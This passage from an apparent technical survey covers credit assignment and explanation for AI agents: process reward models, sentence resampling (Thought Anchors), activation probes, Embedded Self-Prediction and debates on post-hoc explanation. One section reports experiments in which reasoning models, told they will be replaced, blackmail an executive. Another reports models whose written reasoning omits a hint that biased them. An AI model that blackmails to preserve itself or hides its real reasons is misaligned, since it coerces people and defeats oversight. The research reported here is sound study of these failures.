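One completion corrected the misreading, so the hard label counts the wrong step as correct. The mistake is easiest to see in the last column. The values there work like RUDDER's credits. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method by Setlur and colleagues that adds a similar measure of progress to the reward for each step.

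The process reward model then learns to predict the labels. If $r_t$ is its score for step $t$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

After training, it can score a new solution without any completions.

The labels are noisy. If the true chance of success is 20%, all five completions will fail about a third of the time. *SCAN* (2025) points to a deeper problem. The model writing the completions makes its own mistakes, so a correct step can get a low label. An incorrect step can also get a high label, because a strong model may repair an error that would have ruined a weaker model's answer. Its completions would then poorly explain why the weaker model failed.

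Papers also differ on what the score means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for the probability that a step is correct, and notes that others use it for the probability that the solution will end correctly. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses it in the second sense, which is the only one that predicts return. A wrong step can have a high chance of success if the model will probably correct it later, and a correct step can have a low chance if it leads to a very difficult calculation.

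Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested a process reward model that reads the language model's own activations. It is a small network trained to predict the change in success from one paragraph to the next, as in the last column of the table. At the end of each paragraph, the language model produced four candidates for the next step and continued with the one the network scored highest. Three models averaged 72.3% accuracy this way on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They averaged 66.1% when the candidate was chosen at random, which amounts to ordinary sampling, and 67.3% when the model itself judged which candidate was correct. The gain over random choice ranged from 2.3 to 8.3 points. It may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers used the layer that worked best and trained the network on problems from the same collection.

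For agents that use tools, a program can sometimes check the steps directly. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on tasks such as reading text in a series of images and later naming the image that contained a given word. Each task has a list of subgoals, and a rule-based verifier checks whether the agent has met them with valid evidence. The reward for an action is the change in the share of subgoals met, minus a penalty for errors. Unlike the potential-based shaping in the previous section, this reward leaves the agent with partial credit for an unfinished task.

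The agent met every subgoal in 60.0% of 200 test tasks, compared with 48.5% for an agent that trained only on the final answer. The share of correct final answers, a more independent measure because the new reward is based on meeting subgoals, rose from 58.0% to 67.5%. Chen and colleagues also changed how training weights individual actions, which may account for part of the gain. Their verifier can show which subgoal an agent failed to meet, but only because somebody wrote out the subgoals in advance.

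### Regenerating a sentence

A fall in expected success shows where a solution got worse, but it does not show what would have happened if the model had written something else. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this by going back to the point just before a sentence $S_i$ and letting the model continue 100 times. They compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. Continuations whose replacement sentence $T_i$ means much the same as the original don't count. The importance of the sentence is

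$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A'$ is the final answer without the sentence, $A$ is the final answer with it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. If the model answers "19" 30% of the time without the sentence and 90% of the time with it, and otherwise answers "20", the importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. The measure does not show whether the sentence helped or did harm.

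They applied it to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence comes to roughly 288,000 for all 20 solutions.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work were generally more important than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. But calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. The difference makes sense if a plan largely determines which calculations follow.

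One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, for a total of 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. The conversion later led to the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 misses that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

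As a partial check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much each later sentence changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle sentences whose effect another sentence could also produce, which is the same problem as the two keys in the section on masks.

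Resampling works poorly when behaviour is consistent, as did the predictors that gave no credit to a key the agent always takes. If 99 of 100 continuations begin with the same idea, only one is left to compare them with.

### Steps that come back

When a sentence is removed from a language model's text, the model can write it again a few lines later, whereas a Pong player can't go back and hit a missed ball. If the model does this, the removed sentence will seem unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many times they have to regenerate the text before an idea stops returning, and call this count the idea's *resilience*. They calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

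They tested four reasoning models in an invented scenario where an AI assistant learns that a company will replace it, and finds emails revealing that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each model they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of planning sentences. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence.

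The high score for planning is less surprising than it sounds, because a continuation in which the model never plans to threaten anyone will, almost by definition, not contain a threat. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because the models' justification for blackmail could have depended on that thought but apparently didn't. Macar and colleagues don't consider this proof that self-preservation plays no role, since a model's internal computation may differ from what it writes.

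They also tested handwritten replacement sentences. Those expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, and sentences taken from other models also had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit their reasoning. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't affect the model's decision.

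### Causes that the text leaves out

A model's written reasoning may not mention what led to its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer, and for each found a solution that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the solution and let the model continue from there 100 times.

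Keeping more sentences made the model give the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Models that saw a hint also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. The hint had biased many small choices about what to recall and when to double-check. Searching for a few critical sentences would find little here, because the hint's effect is spread across the text.

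A sentence can also predict the answer almost perfectly while barely affecting it. In another experiment, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision. Calling the applicant overqualified, by contrast, made a rejection more likely.

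### Reading expected success from activations

A *probe* is a small model that predicts something from a neural network's internal activations. It takes much less compute than resampling because it needs only the activations from a single solution. Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the language model had written anything, whether it would succeed. They measured accuracy by how often a probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems, while predicting from the question's length alone scored 0.62. By the end of the response, the probes mostly scored above 0.8.

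The probes needed less than 1% of the activations in a layer. When Xu and colleagues set that 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tested. Setting a random 1% to zero left it at 74.6%. In a separate test on one layer, factual recall barely declined. They call these results preliminary evidence, partly because the chosen activations may simply be unusually large. The drop in accuracy shows that the model's reasoning depends on these activations, but they could do something other than estimate its chance of success.

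As *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out, a probe by itself shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A probe may also detect something other than what its designers intended. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in task format entirely explained the result.

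In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared probes with simple rules that don't use activations. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. A probe trained on whether final answers were correct scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77.

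They also wanted to find the step that made a solution fail. Because a model can recover from an error, they define this as the first step after which the success rate stays at or below 10%. If the rates after five steps are 0.6, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, the failing step is the fourth. Some developers use binary search to find the first error with fewer completions, according to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025). This search can go wrong when the success rate recovers.

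The probe was often wrong about these failures. For the larger model, it gave the final answer at least a 50% chance of being correct in 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined, but in only 47% of the wrong solutions that had remained recoverable at every step checked. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, scored the ruined solutions lower than the recoverable ones. The relative scores for the two kinds of failure therefore depend on how researchers train the probe as well as on what the model represents.

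Locating the failing step was harder still. The median failing step came 70% of the way through the solution for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the failing step did no better than this rule in any of ten runs. For the larger model, they tested only one kind of probe, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

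The activations may still contain the information. Averaging five of the probes for the smaller model beat the rule in one of two training set-ups, and the labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 completions per step. A search that used completions instead of a probe came within two steps of the right step in 80.4% of cases, checking an average of 6.6 points per solution. But it reused the completions that had defined the right step, so a search with fresh completions would probably do worse.

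## Whether added predictors make an agent less transparent

Researchers add predictors to make an agent easier to understand, but each predictor is another model to understand, and most contain parameters that nobody can interpret. Examples include a probe that predicts whether a language model will succeed, EDGE's recurrent network, StateMask's mask network and the extra outputs of an agent that forecasts its rewards. Whether a predictor makes the agent more or less transparent depends on what "transparent" means and on where the predictor is placed.

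### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of "interpretability" for models that learn from labelled examples. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take its input and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

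A model can be easy to understand piece by piece but too large to understand as a whole. Each node of a decision tree tests a simple condition, such as whether the agent holds a key, but nobody can keep 10,000 such conditions in mind. Lipton argues that a deep tree may therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason.

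In a third sense, a system is transparent if people can predict its behaviour and check whether they were right. (Lipton's third sense instead concerns the training algorithm, for instance whether one can prove that training will reach a unique solution.) Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that researchers often treat the ability to predict a system's outputs as a key part of explainability. Someone can predict the outputs without following the computation, just as a passenger can know where a lift will stop without knowing how its motor works.

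### The argument against adding a predictor

The argument that predictors reduce transparency has three premises:

1. The predictor is usually opaque itself.
2. It can be wrong about the agent.
3. People may trust it more than it deserves.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made an influential case for the first two. She argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, instead of adding a second model to explain an opaque one. If the opaque model has a flaw, they then have to troubleshoot both.

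She is clearly right about the first sense of transparency, since adding calculations never makes the whole easier to work through. But nobody could work through a policy network with millions of parameters anyway, so little transparency is lost. A predictor may also improve transparency in the second sense. For example, reward decomposition replaces one unexplained number per action with several named ones.

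Rudin supports the second premise by arguing that explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users can't tell whether a given explanation is among the 10% that are wrong.

This argument holds only if the explanation is supposed to reproduce the model. A return predictor only has to forecast outcomes, so it can be wrong but isn't necessarily wrong. In the key game from the first section, the forecast that the door will open 80% of the time is exactly right, although it reproduces none of the policy's calculations.

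Another of Rudin's points applies more directly, which is that one model can approximate another's predictions while using different inputs. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model could use race to match the first one's predictions fairly well, which could lead people to conclude wrongly that the first one used race too. An observer's return predictor makes the same kind of mistake if it relies on a key icon in the corridor and so credits the corridor instead of the hall.

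*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientists also learn from simplified models, and that a simplified explanation can provide understanding if people know where it departs from the truth. For return predictions, people can partly check this by comparing the forecast with the actual return at the end of each episode. But this comparison doesn't show whether the predictor has credited the right steps, and to test that, someone has to change the agent's actions.

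### Do people trust predictors too much?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, so the third premise is about people as well as predictors. An accurate predictor could still lead to over-reliance if people follow it in the few cases where it is wrong.

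*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* provides some evidence on this question. Participants tried to identify the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents. Those who saw reward forecasts were confident or very confident in 180 of their 400 answers, but only about 37% of those 180 were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Participants were also overconfident when they saw a sentence describing only the agent's next action, and were right in 20.8% of the answers they were very confident about.

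People's ratings did not reveal the problem either. They rated their understanding at 3.50 out of 5 for those sentences and 3.56 for the videos, although they were 28.7% accurate with the sentences and 53.0% accurate with the videos. Researchers still use such ratings. *CausalXRL* (2026) assessed trust by asking participants whether they agreed with several statements, including one that they could anticipate the agents' next moves. Their agreement can't show whether they would have anticipated those moves correctly.

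Hatherley and colleagues cite mixed evidence from studies of other AI systems. In one study, people reported about as much trust when explanations contained no information as when they were real. In another, explanations sometimes made people more likely to follow a system's output instead of looking for information themselves. But in a study of chest X-rays, experts who saw highlighted regions were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, which is transparency in the third sense.

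So predictors don't always cause over-trust, but their designers can't assume that people will notice the errors. Even if all three premises are true of a particular predictor, the conclusion also requires that these drawbacks outweigh what people gain from the forecasts. That is plausible for an untested predictor, but much less so for one whose forecasts people have compared with many real outcomes.

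### Four places for a predictor

The consequences of an error depend on how the predictor is connected to the agent.

| Placement | What changes in the agent | What an error means | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted from outside (EDGE) | Nothing | The explanation is wrong, but the agent acts as before | Predict new episodes, then change the actions at the marked steps |
| Acting through a mask (StateMask) | Its actions, while the mask is on | The mask marks the wrong steps | Randomise the steps singly and together |
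| Trained alongside the agent (influence predictors) | Nothing, unless the predictor affects training | The explanation is wrong, and the policy may be worse too | Play out episodes, and train other agents without the predictor |
| Built into the choice of action (Temporal Reward Decomposition) | How it calculates the value of every action | The agent may act on the error | Compare forecasts with outcomes, and see whether changing a forecast changes the action |

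A predictor fitted from outside the agent can do harm only through the people who use it, for instance if developers "repair" a step where the agent made no mistake. A mask changes what happens in the game, and the masked agent may reach states the target agent would never visit. But the target agent's network stays the same, so removing the mask restores its original behaviour.

Predictors trained alongside the agent vary more in how they affect it. An influence predictor learns from the agent's experience without changing the agent. A critic shapes the policy during training, so deleting a bad critic afterward doesn't fix the policy. A predictor that shares layers with the policy can also change the agent, because training the predictor alters the features the policy uses. To find out whether this happened, developers would need to train several agents with the predictor and several without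 it, since two training runs can differ by chance.

An error in a built-in predictor is more dangerous than one in an outside predictor, because the agent may act on it, but it is also more informative. In the key game with the broken lock, the outdated forecast still explains why the agent takes the key, whereas an equally wrong outside predictor would explain nothing. Building the predictor into the agent therefore makes the agent's choices easier to explain, but it also makes the agent's performance depend on the forecasts.

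### Embedded Self-Prediction

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) presents an agent that must base its Q-values on forecasts people can understand. Unlike the parts in reward decomposition, the forecast quantities need not be rewards or add up to the total. For example, a designer could have the agent forecast how much fuel it will use or whether it will land safely.

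The designer first defines a list of features $F(s,a)$. One network forecasts the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$:

$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k F(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big]$$

A second network, the combining network $\hat C$, receives only these forecasts and turns them into a Q-value:

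$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the forecasts determine the policy, which in turn determines what the forecasts should be. Lin and colleagues therefore call the method *Embedded Self-Prediction*, or ESP.

The two networks learn from the same recorded transitions but have different targets. After a transition to state $s'$ with reward $r$ and features $F$, the targets are

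$$\text{forecasts: } F+\gamma\,\hat Q_F(s',a'),\qquad \text{Q-value: } r+\beta\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action with the highest Q-value in $s'$, and $\beta$ is the discount factor for rewards. As in an ordinary DQN, older copies of the networks supply the values for $s'$, which makes training more stable.

Errors in the Q-value change only the combining network. If they also changed the forecasting network, it could learn to output any numbers that helped to predict the return, and an output labelled "fuel" might no longer have anything to do with fuel. Lin and colleagues' proof covers only a version with tables instead of neural networks. It shows that this version learns the best policy and nearly correct forecasts if the features are informative enough and the older copies change rarely enough.

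### Explaining a preference

If the combining network only multiplied each forecast by a fixed weight and added up the results, the explanation would be simple. The contribution of each feature to a preference would be its weight times the difference between the forecasts for the two actions. But a neural network can combine the forecasts in more complicated ways, so ESP uses a method called *integrated gradients*. Let $x_a$ be the forecasts for the preferred action and $x_b$ those for the alternative. The method moves in a straight line from $x_b$ to $x_a$ and averages how strongly the network responds to each feature on the way:

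$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial x_i}\big(x_b+\alpha\,(x_a-x_b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Feature $i$ contributes $\theta_i$ times the difference in its forecasts, and the contributions add up to the difference between the two Q-values.

Suppose a taxi agent forecasts its number of passengers and the average fare, and the combining network has learned to multiply them. Driving to the airport should bring 3 passengers at £4 each, for a Q-value of 12. Driving to the station should bring 1 passenger at £2, for a Q-value of 2. Along the line between the two forecasts, the fare averages £3 and the number of passengers averages 2. The extra 2 passengers therefore contribute 2 × 3 = 6, and the extra £2 in fares contributes 2 × 2 = 4, which add up to the difference of 10 between the Q-values.

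When there are many features, ESP shortens the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, as in reward decomposition.

### Performance and mistakes

Lin and colleagues tested ESP on Lunar Lander, balancing a pole on a cart, and Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, each player buys buildings that produce soldiers in one of two lanes and tries to destroy an enemy base. One agent forecast 17 features: the damage to each of the four bases from each of three types of soldier, which base would end with the lowest health, and whether the game would reach its final wave. Another agent forecast 131 features.

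The experiments compared ESP with an ordinary DQN and with a DQN that had the same layout as ESP but no features to forecast. Each agent trained ten times. In Lunar Lander and the pole task, the agents' performance was not statistically distinguishable near the end of training. In Tug of War, ESP did as well as the other agents or better. Its 17-feature version won nearly every game against the opponent it trained with, while the DQN with the same layout consistently failed to learn. Passing all the information through 17 numbers evidently worked only when the network had useful quantities to forecast.

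ESP therefore did not measurably reduce performance in these tasks. In all three, however, the agent observes a list of numbers instead of an image, and designers could easily find meaningful features among the game's variables. ESP could reduce performance in tasks where such features are harder to find.

The researchers also checked the forecasts by playing out every action from a set of test states. The average errors were small by the end of training. In the pole task, the errors rose at first because the agent began by dropping the pole immediately, which made its future easy to predict.

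Some explanations matched common sense. In one Tug of War state, the agent bought soldiers for the top lane, where the enemy was strong. It predicted that one type of enemy soldier would do 80% damage to the top base if it left the lane undefended, and almost none if it defended it. Other explanations revealed mistakes. When the cart was close to the right edge of its track, the agent correctly pushed left. When Lin and colleagues reversed the state, putting the cart near the left edge, the agent still pushed left. The explanation showed that the agent was responding to the angle of the pole and giving too little weight to the edge.

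In another Tug of War game, against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent had enough money to defend its bottom base but spent little there, and lost. The explanation showed that the agent put more weight on the damage it expected to do in the top lane. Lin and colleagues think this happened because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack. They did not run a user study, so these examples show what experts on the game can find, but not whether others would find it.

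### What the combining network leaves unexplained

In an ESP agent, one opaque network produces a readable list of forecasts and another combines them. The list shows what the agent expects but not why. The contributions measure how much each forecast matters for one preference, without revealing the general rule that the combining network follows.

In the taxi example, an extra £1 in the average fare is worth 2 points when the agent compares the airport with the station. If the agent compares the airport with a third destination that would bring 3 passengers at £2 each, an extra £1 is worth 3 points, because there are 3 passengers all along the line. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the first would predict the second wrongly. They would need to see many comparisons to work out that the network multiplies the number of passengers by the average fare.

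The contributions also depend on the method. If we instead increase the number of passengers first and the fare afterwards, the passengers contribute 2 × 2 = 4 and the fares 2 × 3 = 6. These figures also add up to 10, but the ranking is reversed. Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if it adds up to the difference in Q-values, so more than one explanation can be sound. The straight line may also pass through combinations of forecasts that could never occur in the game, and the network's responses to those combinations may be arbitrary.

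Errors in the forecasts could also make the explanation misleading. If the forecasting network always overestimates fuel use near a cliff, the combining network could learn to use high fuel forecasts as a sign of the cliff. The explanation would then attribute the agent's caution to fuel. Training the two networks separately doesn't prevent this, because the combining network still learns from whatever forecasts it receives.

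Playing out the alternatives can help locate a mistake. If the Tug of War agent's damage forecasts proved correct, the mistake would be in how the combining network weighed them, and if not, it would be at least partly in the forecasting network. The 131-feature agent made some obviously wrong forecasts, such as a negative number of surviving soldiers. Lin and colleagues suggest forcing these outputs to be at least zero, but that would also remove an easy way to notice that the forecasts were unreliable.

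A combining network that could only add weighted forecasts would avoid most of these problems. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the network adds the forecasts without weighting them. But Lin and colleagues point out that more complicated combinations are necessary when designers can't find features that produce good decisions when simply added together.

### Does a retrained agent explain the original?

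Developers who already have a trained agent may not want to start over with a new design. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers and colleagues replaced existing agents with ones that forecast rewards, but did not report how often the replacements chose the same actions as the originals.

If a replacement agent chose the same action as the original in every state they could reach, their future rewards would be the same on average, since these depend only on the policy and the environment. An accurate forecast for the replacement would therefore also be accurate for the original. But it might not show what rewards the original agent predicted, or which features of the state its choice depended on.

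Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) demonstrated this gap in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal policy for a taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random starting points. They then checked each network's behaviour exactly by working out every state it could reach and every transition between those states. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always succeeded.

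Saliency scores nevertheless ranked the input features differently for different networks in this group. Fuel came second for some and third for others. The differences in the published rankings are modest, and all the rankings put the same feature first. But the networks also behaved differently when the task became longer. The table shows the probability that each of five networks from the group would complete all the jobs.

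| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

If network 3 were the original agent and network 2 its replacement, no test on five jobs could distinguish them, but using network 2 to predict how network 3 would handle seven jobs would give completely wrong answers. Gross and colleagues conclude that identical behaviour can have different but equally valid explanations. That is true if an explanation only has to fit the behaviour, but an explanation of how network 2 makes its choices may be false of network 3.

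The simplest solution is to deploy the retrained agent instead of the original. The forecasts then come from the agent people use, so they don't need to explain the original. This doesn't help an investigator who wants to know why the original agent caused an accident. The investigator could fit forecasts to the original policy without retraining it, but these would show only what was likely to follow from the agent's actions, not how it chose them.

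### Agents that people can read

Rudin proposes avoiding opaque models instead. She argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team correct problems in the data.

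Many researchers have tried this in reinforcement learning. Saulières lists 54 works that train a policy in a readable form, such as rules, a decision tree or an equation. Of these, 20 are on hierarchical policies, and some of those were not designed for explanation. Another 34 works train a readable model to imitate an opaque policy. Such a model can earn much less reward than the original or much more, as the imitations of the spacecraft agent showed.

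A policy can be easy to read without showing what its actions will lead to. In the key game, the policy is simply to take the key, go left and push the door. Anyone can follow the whole computation, and each part has a meaning. But someone who has never seen the game couldn't tell from these rules why the agent accepts a penalty for taking the key, or that the door will stay shut in one episode out of five. A forecast of the rewards would show both, and because the agent doesn't use the forecast to choose its actions, the policy would remain just as easy to read.
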